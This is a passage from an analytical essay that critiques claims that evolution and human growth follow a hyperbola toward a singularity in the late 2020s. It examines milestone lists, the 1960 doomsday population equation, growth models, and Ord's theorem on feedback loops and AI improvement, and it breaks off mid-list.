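The format of a list can also determine how far apart its milestones fall. Sagan compressed the history of the universe into a calendar year, in which each second stands for almost 500 years. His last 11 milestones, from the first dynasties of Sumer and Egypt to the space age, come 400 to 500 years apart, with no acceleration. Modis noticed this and suspected that Sagan had looked for something to report in each second.

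Modis's procedure raises a similar problem. He sorted the 302 dates into intervals that grow logarithmically longer towards the past, and chose the intervals so that each would contain one cluster. If the intervals lengthen by a roughly constant factor and each yields one milestone, the milestones will be roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Modis found the clusters first, by plotting the dates at several scales, but clusters have no sharp edges, and his choices still favoured even spacing.

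Hindsight cannot explain the whole pattern, and some acceleration surely took place. Twenty milestones spaced evenly over four billion years would be 200 million years apart, with all of human history in the last gap, and few people would accept that list as a fair summary. For its first two billion years or so, life consisted of cells without nuclei, and better records of that period would not reveal changes as large as agriculture or writing. It is much harder to establish from such lists that the acceleration followed a hyperbola with an exponent of 1 and a singularity in the late 2020s.

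### Do two independent lists settle it?

Korotayev shared some of these doubts. He writes that he had many complaints about how the milestones were selected, described and dated, and that he began to take the lists seriously only when both gave almost the same equation.

Korotayev replies to the charge of selection that Modis and Panov worked independently. Neither knew of the other's project, and they had no sources in common. Modis used Western works in English. Of the 30 works cited in the Russian version of Panov's article, 18 are by Russian scientists, nine are translations and only three are in English. The English version also cites the Encyclopaedia Britannica, which Modis used, so Korotayev worked from the Russian one. The results also differ considerably. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has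 ten milestones and Panov seven, with little correspondence between them.

This rules out copying, but the two men may still have chosen their milestones in the same way. Both were physicists working at about the same time, and both wanted a short list of comparable turning points from the deep past to the present. Two people who choose in the same way can produce the same spacing from different sources.

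Panov's dates for human history also came from writers who already believed that history was accelerating: the historian Igor Diakonov, and Kapitza (1996) in *The phenomenological theory of world population growth*. According to Panov, Diakonov had written of an approaching "singularity of history", and Kapitza had proposed that each period was shorter than the last by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Panov's own factor of 2.67 falls inside that range. He takes this as confirmation, but for the historical half of his list, the result is close to an assumption already built into the dates.

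The differences between the lists are also awkward for Korotayev, who treats them as a sign that the result is robust. If two lists name different events for the same period and still produce the same curve, the curve may depend little on which events are chosen. It could reflect either a real tempo of evolution that any reasonable sample would reveal or the compilers' habit of spacing entries evenly on a logarithmic scale.

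The closest match, between 2027 and 2029, is the weakest evidence. Both dates depend on the last few gaps between milestones, and the lists all include one milestone in 1950 and another in the early or middle 1990s. Korotayev says that a large degree of coincidence must be involved in the similarity of these dates, and in their similarity to the 2027 given by Heinz von Foerster's equation for world population.

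### Why R² is so high

The R² of 0.999 is less impressive than it would be for most data, because it is calculated on the logarithms of the rate and of the time remaining, and the rate changes by a factor of more than 100 million over Modis's list. Over such a wide range, even large errors barely lower R². The curve misses a typical gap between milestones by about 20%. For instance, it puts 1.1 million years between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens*, while the list has 1.6 million.

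The two quantities also depend on each other, because both are calculated from the same dates. A gap can never be longer than the time remaining when it begins. In Modis's list, every gap is between a third and three quarters of the time then remaining until 2029, so the points cannot lie far from a hyperbola. Even 27 dates placed at random on a logarithmic scale over the same range would typically give an R² of about 0.97.

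The actual figures are higher than that, so the entries are more evenly spaced than chance would make them. The even spacing could be a real regularity of evolution, but it would also result if the compiler took one milestone from each logarithmic interval or avoided listing two revolutions close together.

*Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev 2024), a later paper, shows the problem with this method. It applies the method to the phases of the universe after the Big Bang, when change was slowing down, and obtains an R² of 0.999996. The abstract calls this accuracy astonishing, but the body of the paper concedes that the correlation "seems too good" and follows from the definition of the rate, "independent of the data".

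The early phases differ enormously in length. One ends 10^-36 seconds after the Big Bang and the next at 10^-32 seconds, ten thousand times later, so the second phase's length nearly equals the time at which it ends. Korotayev assigned each phase's rate, which is one divided by its length, to the middle of the phase, at about half that time. The rate multiplied by the time is therefore almost exactly one half, whatever happened in the phase, and his fitted constant is 0.549.

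The paper suggests numbering the events and checking whether each event's time from the singularity changes by a constant factor at each step, which is essentially Panov's method. This is a better test because the horizontal axis no longer depends on the dates. The cosmic series then scores only 0.97. The test still cannot show whether the compiler chose the events fairly.

### A mechanism that would produce a hyperbola

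A process that should generate such a curve would be another kind of evidence. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) propose one in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, based on the biologist Stuart Kauffman's theory of the adjacent possible, in which new things arise as combinations of things that already exist.

A set of M elements can form M(M - 1)/2 pairs, a larger number of triples, and so on. Bellina and colleagues assume that a combination of i elements succeeds at a rate proportional to α^i, where α lies between 0 and 1, so larger combinations succeed less often. Adding up these rates over all combinations gives almost exactly (1 + α)^M. The number of elements therefore grows according to dM/dt = ν(1 + α)^M, where ν sets the time scale.

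Each new element multiplies the rate of innovation by the same factor, 1 + α. If ρ is the rate dM/dt, then dρ/dt = βρ², where β = ln(1 + α). This is Korotayev's equation, with C equal to 1/β. The fits give α = 0.670 for Modis's list and 0.837 for Panov's, so C is 1.95 for Modis's list and 1.64 for Panov's.

The model shows that a simple, plausible process can produce a hyperbolic rate, but it is much weaker evidence that evolution worked this way. The model combines the milestones themselves, which would mean combining, for example, the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs with the invention of writing. Real combinations involve genes, tools and ideas, which are vastly more numerous. The fitted value of α also mostly restates the spacing of the milestones. If each milestone in a list is r times as old as the one before it, β is 1 - r, and a more detailed list of the same history would give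 a different α.

The same framework fits US patents, which combine technological codes, the categories that describe what an invention does. The number of patents grows exponentially with the number of codes. Until 1980 the number of codes grew linearly, so patents grew exponentially over time, with no singularity. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how fast new elements enter the system as well as on combination.

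Bellina and colleagues also argue that the singularity is a product of treating time as continuous. Real innovations come one at a time, and a model that advances in fixed steps, such as a year, gives a finite number at every date. Their own forecast doesn't fully support this. It moves from one milestone to the next and places two future milestones in 2045 and 2065, the second after the singularity date of their continuous model. Each gap is about 66% as long as the previous one, shrinking from 45 years to 30 and then to 20. These gaps also have a finite sum, so if the procedure continued indefinitely, it would place infinitely many milestones before about 2103, although Bellina and colleagues warn against using it that far ahead.

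### How uncertain the date is

Korotayev gives no margin of error for 2027 or 2029. Bellina and colleagues estimated t* with their own fitting method and obtained 2058 ± 18 for Modis's list and 2016 ± 3 for Panov's. The 2058 figure is too late because they counted Modis's dates back from 2020 instead of 2000, as Modis had, which moved his transistor milestone from 1950 to 1970. Correcting this lowers t* to about 2038, which puts 2029 well within the margin of error.

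The second date has already passed. Bellina and colleagues see this as a sign of how arbitrary such dates are, since t* depends strongly on where the data end. They conclude that a reliable estimate is "almost impossible".

Other calculations support them. Korotayev reports that the Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko, using his own series and a different method, placed the singularity in 1981.

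| Calculation | Data | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | Phases of thought | 1921 or 2025 |
| Grinchenko, 2001 | His own series | 1981 |
| Modis, exponential fit | Modis's list | About 2025 |
| Korotayev | Modis's list | 2029 |
| Bellina and colleagues, dates corrected | Modis's list | About 2038 |
| Panov | Panov's list | 2004 ± 15 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Panov's list | 2016 ± 3 |
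| Korotayev | Panov's list | 2027 |

Panov's list alone gives dates from 2004 to 2027, depending on how one fits the curve and whether one includes the collapse of the Communist bloc. Neither list is precise enough to support a forecast that something will happen in 2027 or 2029 in particular.

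## World population and output, where a hyperbola has already ended

World population is a better test than a list of milestones because measuring it doesn't require choosing which events are important. Population grew along something close to a hyperbola for centuries, then left that curve in the late twentieth century. The singularity date, when the hyperbola would have reached infinity, has now passed.

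### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth. This assumption produces a logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in a milk bottle well. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be different because they can communicate. A larger population can cooperate in more ways against natural hazards, so its relative growth rate might rise with its size.

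They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 - t)^0.99

where N is the number of people. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost a plain hyperbola. It typically missed the estimates by about 7%, and the singularity date had a margin of error of five and a half years. The exact day was a joke, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026): 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

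The three also calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the population figures of their own time. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of it, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. If the early figures were accurate, this would be strong evidence for the curve, since the date it predicts would have stayed roughly the same for a thousand years.

Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), he wanted to show that a population growing at an ever faster rate was heading for trouble, and he called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to keep the world's population at a chosen level. He suggested, among other things, a heavy tax on families with more than two children. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with him and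 describes it as tongue-in-cheek, meant partly to show that it is hopeless to project a fixed model onto a system that can regulate itself.

### When the curve broke

Korotayev uses a simpler version of the equation, 215,000/(2027 - t), which gives the population in millions. It fits estimates for the years 1000 to 1970 with an R² of 0.996. The table compares both versions with UN estimates, in billions of people.

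| Year | 1960 equation | Korotayev's version | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 30.7 | 7.9 |

About 8.3 billion people were alive when the date passed, based on the figure published in October in TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

Accounts differ on when the curve stopped fitting. Korotayev says population began to diverge from it in the early 1970s, while the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter only around 1993. They disagree partly because the 1960 equation at first underestimated population. In 1987 *Science* published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which Stuart Umpleby lists on his website. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population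 was still ahead of the equation's prediction in 1994, halfway to doomsday.

The growth rate had peaked much earlier, in the 1960s, at a little over 2% a year. To stay on the 1960 curve, population had to grow by 1.6% in 1965, 1.9% in 1975 and 3.7% in 2000. Actual growth dropped below the required rate in the mid-1970s, but by then the population was well above the curve, which took nearly twenty years to catch up. The break was therefore visible in population size only about three decades after the growth rate peaked.

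Growth then fell to about 1.2% a year in the early 2000s and 0.8% in 2025, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025). The yearly increase has also fallen, from just over 90 million people around 1990 to 69 million. Population has therefore slowed in three of the four senses set out earlier: its relative and absolute growth rates have fallen, and its acceleration has ended.

World population should stop rising later this century. The UN's latest projections, from 2024, have it peaking in the 2080s at around 10.3 billion and falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion* quotes the head of the UN's population division, who put the chance of a peak this century at about 80%. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick calculate a much earlier peak of 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年*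 (2026).

Korotayev describes the recent slowdown as logistic, and the S-shape fits so far. But a logistic curve levels off near its ceiling, while both projections have population falling after the peak. It would keep falling for as long as women had too few children to replace each generation.

### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer gave what became the standard explanation of the long acceleration. His model has three parts.

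Everyone has the same small chance of thinking of something useful, and once one person has invented the plough, everyone else can copy it. A population twice as large therefore improves technology twice as fast. If A is the level of technology and P is population, dA/dt = gAP, where g measures how inventive people are.

Land, however, is fixed. At any given level of technology, more people on the same land means less for each of them, so income per person is A/P^b, where b is a constant between 0 and 1.

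Finally, Kremer followed Malthus in assuming that people raise more children whenever income is above subsistence. Population then grows until income falls back to subsistence, so better technology ends up supporting more people instead of richer ones. This makes P proportional to A^(1/b).

Together the three parts give dP/dt = (g/b)P², whose solution is a hyperbola. With Korotayev's constant, each additional billion people adds about 0.47 percentage points to the yearly growth rate. At today's population, growth should be about 3.9% a year, but it is less than a quarter of that.

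Kremer also had evidence that did not depend on fitting a curve. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island, and for roughly ten thousand years their peoples exchanged almost no ideas. If larger populations invent more, the regions with more people should have moved ahead. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had farming and cities. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, the Tasmanians had fewer tools than the mainlanders, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This order matches Kremer's model, though five regions make a small sample and the Old World also had more plants and animals suited to farming.

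Bellina and colleagues derive the same equation by treating reproduction as an interaction between pairs of people, since the number of possible pairs rises with the square of the population. This is less convincing than Kremer's explanation, because a woman in a country of 100 million has ten times as many potential partners as a woman in a country of 10 million but does not have ten times as many children. Kremer's explanation doesn't depend on the number of potential partners, only on a larger population producing more ideas.

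### The fall in births

The demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones, ended the hyperbola. Medicine, sanitation and better food supplies first cut deaths while families go on having as many children as before, so population grows very fast. Much of the world was at this stage in 1960. Later, births fall too. Demographers point to several causes: more children survive, more women go to school and take paid work, contraception spreads, and children in cities cost more to raise than they earn.

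*In 1963, the average woman on had about 5.3 children* (James, 2026) puts the current average at about 2.2, close to the number needed to replace each generation. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think the world may have dropped below replacement level in 2026. 红星新闻 reports that they found fertility still trending down in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of it stabilizing anywhere.

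A shortage of food or space did not cause population growth to slow. A shortage would have raised death rates and made people poorer. Instead, average life expectancy rose from about 50 years around 1960 to about 73 today, and average income rose several times over. Fertility also fell first in the richest countries, which could most easily have fed more children. Fear of shortages played a part in China, where the government limited most couples to one child from around 1980. But fertility also fell steeply in Brazil, Thailand and many other countries that had no such rule.

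Only the third part of Kremer's model failed. People kept having ideas and ideas kept raising output, but higher incomes no longer led parents to have more children. Kremer knew this and let population growth fall at high incomes in a fuller version of his model.

Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation but hardly fair to the paper, which said that an average family of just over two children would hold population steady. Von Foerster and his coauthors expected that to require taxes or laws, but most couples did it without either.

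*1960* (Alexander, 2019) calls the result a cancelled singularity. Industry could invest its growing wealth in machines, but the machines did not think of new ideas as the missing people would have. Alexander suggests that AI might change this.

### World output since 1973

World output, the total value of goods and services produced in a year, seems to have followed an even steeper curve. Korotayev and his co-workers fitted the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates with a "quadratic hyperbola", C/(t* - t)², and got a singularity at 2005. Korotayev notes that Rein Taagepera had found the same date in 1976 from older figures.

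Output would follow a squared hyperbola if population and output per person both followed ordinary hyperbolas with the same singularity date, since output is their product. Bellina and colleagues explain the square by assuming instead that output grows at a relative rate proportional to population. If population is C/(t* - t) and the constant of proportionality is c, output is proportional to 1/(t* - t)^(cC), which is quadratic only if cC happens to equal 2. On either account, population and output should share a singularity date. The fitted dates, 2027 for population and 2005 for output, are 22 years apart, which suggests that at least one of the curves is only a rough description.

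The quadratic curve fit world output well until 1973. It implies that output grew by a factor of 2.95 between 1950 and 1973, and Maddison's estimates give almost exactly 3. For 1973 to 2000 it implies a factor of 41, but output actually grew by a factor of about 2.3.

Korotayev places the turning point in 1973, the year of the first oil crisis. The relative growth rate of world output averaged almost 5% a year from 1950 to 1973 and has averaged a little over 3% since. This was not an inflection point in output itself, which still grows by more each year than it did then. The world economy is now about five times as large as in 1973, so 3% of it is roughly three times as much as 5% was then.

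Population and output thus stopped growing hyperbolically at about the same time. Population is now heading for a peak, while output has kept growing roughly exponentially, at a fairly steady percentage rate. There is no sign of a ceiling on output in fifty years of data.

### Is 1973 a turning point or a run of bad luck?

David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, took a different view of the slow decades in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). A plague or a war leaves a smaller economy for every later generation to build on, but fitting an ordinary curve treats each departure from it as an isolated error. Roodman therefore used a stochastic model, in which random shocks push output up or down and growth continues from the new level.

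He fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The relative growth rate rose roughly with output to the power 0.55, so each doubling of output raised the growth rate by about 46%. For a quadratic hyperbola, the power is 0.5 and the increase is 41%. Because of the random shocks, the model has no single singularity date, but output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of its simulations.

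Roodman did not believe that output would become infinite. He showed that adding natural resources that the economy can use up to his model may turn the explosion into a collapse, and he concluded only that long-run history gives little support to the usual assumption of steady growth.

His date is so much later than 2005 because he treats the years since 1973 as a setback, after which growth should speed up again. We can roughly estimate the size of that setback by ignoring the shocks, in which case a curve with a power of 0.55 reaches infinity after 1/(0.55 × growth rate) years. Reaching it 28 years after 2019 would require growth of about 6.5% in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. Chance could explain a few slow years, but half a century of them, beginning soon after population growth peaked, looks more like a lasting change. A model based only on past output cannot represent the fall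 in births.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, doubted that there had ever been a hyperbola. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) he argued that the figures for most of the last twelve thousand years are too poor to show whether growth was speeding up. Kremer's statistical result depends heavily on the last few centuries, when growth certainly accelerated. The earlier record fits just as well with slow growth that had no clear trend before a single jump around the Industrial Revolution, which would give no reason to expect another jump.

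The 1960 equation gives about 95 million people for the year 1, close to the estimates then available, but most later estimates lie between 170 and 300 million. Historians have thus revised the starting point of the curve by a factor of two or three, far more than the 7% by which the equation typically missed its data, which makes Charlemagne's forecast much less convincing. Early output figures are no more reliable, because scholars mostly calculate ancient output by multiplying a guess at the population by an income close to subsistence. The output series therefore adds little independent evidence.

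A newer fit also supports Garfinkel. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that population at first grew exponentially, by about 0.03% a year, then gradually faster. In his fit, growth became hyperbolic only around 1700, with a singularity in 2030. The hyperbolic phase would then have lasted less than three centuries.

This weakens the claim that one law governed human growth from prehistory to 1970, but not the evidence that growth changed afterwards. Population figures since 1950, which rest largely on censuses, show growth rising and then falling, regardless of how accurate the ancient estimates are.

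### Ideas in a shrinking world

If people are the source of ideas, a falling population should eventually slow technology too. The Stanford economist Charles Jones worked out how in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). As in Kremer's model, new ideas come from people, but population now follows its own path whatever happens to income. The level of technology, A, obeys

dA/dt = αN · A^(1-β)

where N is population and α is a constant. If β is zero, a given number of people always improve technology by the same percentage. If β is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Jones and three colleagues had earlier estimated β at about 3 for the US economy.

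The outcome depends on both β and the path of population:

| Population | β = 0 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Grows exponentially | Doubly exponential growth | Exponential growth |
| Stays constant | Exponential growth | Smaller gains each year, but no ceiling |
| Shrinks exponentially | A ceiling | A lower ceiling |

The last row follows from adding up all future person-years. If population falls by 1% a year for ever, roughly the rate that would follow if women averaged 1.5 children, the total is 100 times the present population. Because that total is finite, so is the progress people can make. Suppose technology is improving by 2% a year when the decline begins. It eventually levels off at e², or 7.4 times its starting level, if β = 0, and at about 1.9 times if β = 3.

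Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet". Living standards stagnate while the population shrinks towards zero. He contrasts it with an "Expanding Cosmos", in which population and knowledge both keep growing. Which one occurs depends on whether women have, on average, slightly more or slightly fewer children than are needed to replace the population.

*Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (2026), a working paper by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott, covers the last 70 years. Straus, in *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, summarizes the result as showing that lower birth rates have not reduced GDP. This does not contradict Jones, because his ceiling applies to a world in which every country is shrinking, and that has not happened yet. World population grew throughout those 70 years, and a country with few births can still use ideas from everywhere else.

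His model also leaves time for other changes. Only a small share of people do research, but that share has been rising for decades, and many talented people in poorer countries still have no chance to become scientists. Bringing more of them into research could keep the number of researchers growing long after population peaks, though not forever, since the share cannot exceed 100%. After that, technology could rise above the ceiling only if birth rates recovered or machines did the research.

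## From singularity to slowdown, premise by premise

World population left its hyperbola decades before the curve would have become infinite, and Korotayev expects global evolution as a whole to do the same. His argument for a slowdown has five steps:

1. The pace of global evolution has followed a hyperbola for about four billion years, with a singularity date, t*, in the late 2020s.
2. No real quantity becomes infinite.
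3. The pattern must therefore break before t*.
4. World population followed the same type of curve, which gave way to a logistic slowdown a few decades before its own singularity date.
5. The singularity date therefore marks an inflection point, after which the pace of global evolution falls over the long term, and this slowdown has already begun.

The hyperbola is in doubt because much of it may result from how compilers spaced the entries in their milestone lists. Even a perfect hyperbola would not be enough to show that a slowdown will follow.

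### How late the curve could break

A few measures become infinite without violating any law of nature, such as the average time between errors of a machine that stops making them. But an infinite milestone rate would mean infinitely many major events in a finite time, which is physically impossible, so the rate must stop following the hyperbola before t*.

This sets only the latest possible date for the break. On Korotayev's curve for Modis's list, milestones were coming once every 27 years in 1973. The rate would be about two a year one year before t* and about 25 a year one month before t*. If the curve broke at that point, the rate would have stayed finite but risen more than six hundredfold since 1973. Korotayev sees no reason to expect an acceleration of "many orders of magnitude", but the impossibility of infinity does not rule one out. He also needs a reason to expect an early break.

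### What can follow a hyperbola

The largest gap in the argument lies between a pattern that breaks and a pace that falls. Suppose that the milestone rate followed the curve 2/(2029 - t) until 1973, when it stood at one every 28 years, and then did one of four things:

| After 1973 | Rate in 2100 | Milestones from 1973 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| The pace stays constant | One every 28 years | 4.5 |
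| The pace keeps growing by 1.8% a year, as it did in 1973 | One every 3 years | 17 |
| The pace retraces its earlier rise in reverse | One every 92 years | 2.4 |
| Civilization collapses | None | 0 |

After 1973, the pace of change could fall, hold steady, grow exponentially or collapse. All four futures match the hyperbola up to that year and stay finite. A fifth possibility is a new regime in which the old kind of milestone no longer measures the pace well, just as new species stopped being a good guide to it once people began to farm. Korotayev forecasts a falling pace, so he needs grounds other than the mathematics of the hyperbola to rule out the other four.

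### Population as a precedent

Korotayev relies on world population to fill the gap. It followed a hyperbola with almost the same singularity date, and its growth is now slowing along something like a logistic curve. He therefore says there are "all grounds" to think that global evolution has begun to slow too.

World output is also a precedent, but after leaving its hyperbola it kept growing roughly exponentially, whereas population has moved towards a peak. Korotayev counts output's path as deceleration, which is accurate only for the relative growth rate. The two precedents therefore do not show whether to expect a peak or exponential growth for milestones.

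The population hyperbola also describes a level, while the milestone hyperbola describes a rate. Bellina and colleagues accuse earlier work, including Korotayev's, of treating the two patterns as products of the same process. This is partly unfair, since Korotayev's appendix explains the difference in detail, but he doesn't apply it to his forecast. If the milestone rate corresponds to population, and population levels off, then the rate should level off too, and milestones would keep coming at a steady pace.

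### A test with Korotayev's own equations

In an appendix, Korotayev tries to explain why population and the milestone rate followed the same law. He links them with two equations, which might be called an inventor equation and a capacity equation. In these equations, N is population, n is the number of milestones so far, and c, k and α are constants.

- Inventor equation: dn/dt = cN. Twice as many people produce milestones twice as fast.
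- Capacity equation: N = kα^n. Population multiplies by α from each milestone to the next.

The evidence comes from calculations by Alexey Fomin, which Korotayev reports. Fomin found that the human population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, while the gaps between revolutions shrank by about the same factor. Panov himself estimated that the gaps shrank by a factor of 2.67, which is within this range.

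In *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, Leonid Grinin, Anton Grinin and Korotayev add some support for the inventor equation. They counted technological turning points over the last 40,000 years and found a correlation of 0.93 between their frequency and world population. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that rise steeply towards the present will be highly correlated.

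As long as population grew hyperbolically, the two equations agreed. If N = C/(t* - t), the inventor equation makes the milestone rate a hyperbola directly. The capacity equation gives n = A - ln(t* - t)/ln α, where A is a constant, and differentiating this gives

dn/dt = 1/(ln α × (t* - t))

This is also a hyperbola with the same singularity date. With α = 2.67, its constant is 1.02, whereas Korotayev's fit to Panov's list gave 1.886. Most of the difference is because Korotayev dated each rate to the start of its gap. He notes that using the middle instead brings the constant closer to 1 than to 2.

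Taken together, however, the equations require population to grow hyperbolically for as long as both hold. Differentiating the capacity equation gives dN/dt = ln α × N × dn/dt, and replacing dn/dt with cN turns this into dN/dt = c ln α × N². Population stopped growing in this way in the late twentieth century, so at least one of the equations must have stopped holding. Korotayev does not discuss which one, and the forecast depends on it:

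| | Inventor equation | Capacity equation |
|---|---|---|
| The pace depends on | The number of people | The percentage growth of population |
| Pace today, compared with 1970 | 2.2 times as fast | 0.4 times as fast |
| When the pace peaks | In the 2080s, on UN projections | In the 1960s |
| If population stays constant | Milestones keep coming at a steady pace | Milestones stop |
| If population halves | The pace halves | The number of past milestones falls by 0.7 |

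The capacity equation would support Korotayev's claim that the slowdown has already begun. It would even mean an end to milestones. World population was about 5.4 billion at Panov's last entry and 5.7 billion at Modis's, so the next milestone would not come until it reached 14 or 15 billion, which the UN does not expect. When population declines, the equation implies that past milestones are undone, which is impossible.

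The fall in births also suggests that the capacity equation is the one that failed, because it assumes that better technology leads to more people. The inventor equation assumes only that more people have more ideas.

If the inventor equation still holds, the pace of global evolution has more than doubled since 1970 and will keep rising for as long as population does. The yearly increase in population peaked around 1990, so acceleration has been weakening since then. The pace would begin to fall only after population peaked, and on the UN's figures, the pace in 2100 would be just 1% below its maximum.

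The inventor equation may be too simple. Charles Jones and his colleagues estimated that new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If so, even a constant population would produce milestones more and more slowly. That would produce the slowdown Korotayev expects, but the evidence for it comes from studies of research productivity and does not depend on a singularity date.

### Has the slowdown already begun?

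The milestone lists cannot show a slowdown that started in the 1970s. Their last gaps begin in 1950 and end in the 1990s, so any change of pace in 1973 falls inside a single gap. In Panov's list this gap is 41 years, exactly what Korotayev's curve gives. In Modis's list it is 45 years, against 38 on the curve, but the curve is typically off by about 20%. Since then, Modis has counted fewer milestones than the curve implies, though someone else could easily have counted more.

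Korotayev therefore relies on other evidence. He cites about twenty works on slowing technological and economic growth, including Robert Gordon's on the American economy. He also quotes LePoire, who lists these causes: more expensive energy, limited natural resources, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics, and the growing cost of looking after the environment. These are reasonable grounds for expecting a slowdown, and they don't depend on fitting a hyperbola to milestones.

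Korotayev also leaves it unclear how the turning point relates to t*. He puts it in the early 1970s for population, more than fifty years before t*, and "a few decades" before t* for the milestone lists. Korotayev then cites Grinchenko, who dated the singularity to 1981 and thought the slowdown followed it, and says this agrees very well with his own turning point of 1973. If the slowdown can begin fifty years before t*, or just after it, we can infer little about the date of the slowdown from the date of the singularity.

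### Whether the singularity date reveals a limit

Bellina and colleagues reject the inference from the singularity date, t*, to a slowdown. They accept that finite resources will slow many systems. But the equations fitted to milestones and population have no terms for resources or ceilings, so they cannot be used to predict when a limit will take effect. They add that a model that advances in fixed steps has no singularity, and conclude that the singularity date is "practically unrelated to any constraints or deceleration".

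This is a little too strong, because one kind of limit does produce an inflection point near t*. Take a hyperbola that starts at 10 and reaches infinity in year 100, and add a ceiling K in the same way as in the logistic equation:

dX/dt = (X²/1,000) × (1 - X/K)

Growth is now fastest at two thirds of the ceiling. The table gives the date at which X reaches that level.

| Ceiling | Level at the inflection point | Year of the inflection point |
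|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 114 |
| 1,000 | 667 | 104 |
| 1,000,000 | 667,000 | 100 |

If only a ceiling of this kind stops the growth, t* is a fair estimate of when the inflection point will come, especially if the ceiling is high. But t* can't be used to estimate how high the ceiling is. With a ceiling of one million, X climbs from 1,000 to 667,000 in about a year before its growth begins to slow. This example has both Kurzweil's acceleration and the inflection point that Korotayev presents as the alternative to it.

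Population did not behave like this. Its yearly increase peaked around 1990, about 37 years before t*, because couples chose to have fewer children, which no one could have predicted from the hyperbola. Bellina and colleagues are therefore right about the case on which Korotayev's argument depends.

### Why a singularity needs ever shorter cycles

The objection that real processes move in steps holds only if the steps cannot keep getting shorter. Ord's August 2026 theorem gives the exact condition for any process that advances through a feedback loop.

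With steps of fixed length, even extremely fast growth stays finite after any number of steps. Suppose each step adds the square of the current value. In continuous time, this growth would follow a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in a finite time. In steps, starting from 2, the next values are 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million.

Ord then lets the length of the steps vary. The generation time is the time that one turn of the feedback loop takes. His theorem states that a process reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if:

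- its generation times add up to a finite total, and
- its gains add up to infinity.

If the generation times have a finite total and the gains have an infinite one, infinitely many generations fit into a finite time and carry the process past every level. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations can occur before any given date, and their finite gains add up to a finite total. If the gains have a finite total over all generations, the process never gets past that total.

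Larger gains cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Ord imagines a loop in which the nth generation takes 1/n units of time and multiplies ability, A, by 2^A. Ability grows extremely fast but never reaches infinity, because the generation times have no finite sum. In another loop, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to ability. If the units are years, ability in this loop reaches infinity after about 101 years.

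The hyperbola of milestones meets both of Ord's conditions. The gaps between milestones shrink by a roughly constant factor, so their sum is finite, and each milestone adds one to the count. A minimum gap would prevent the singularity. For example, if a major change took at least ten years to spread through the world, Korotayev's curve for Modis's list would have had to break around 2008. After that, the pace would stop rising but could stay at its highest level ever, with a milestone every ten years, more than four times as often as between 1950 and 1995.

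A minimum generation time has a larger effect when each generation multiplies ability than when it adds a fixed amount. In Solomonoff's example, each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last, and speed becomes infinite in year 4. Suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce new chips.

| Year | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
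|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | no meaning | 512 |
| 6 | no meaning | 8,192 |

With the minimum, speed doubles four times a year, so it grows sixteenfold every year. The hyperbolic pattern ends before its singularity date, as Korotayev's argument requires. Yet growth has not slowed. Its relative rate has only stopped rising, at a level far above the 41% a year at which the process began.

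### From human speed to a ceiling

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some of the loops that improve AI are slow. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and finding a better way to train a model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

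He considers the following sequence plausible:

1. People do all the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
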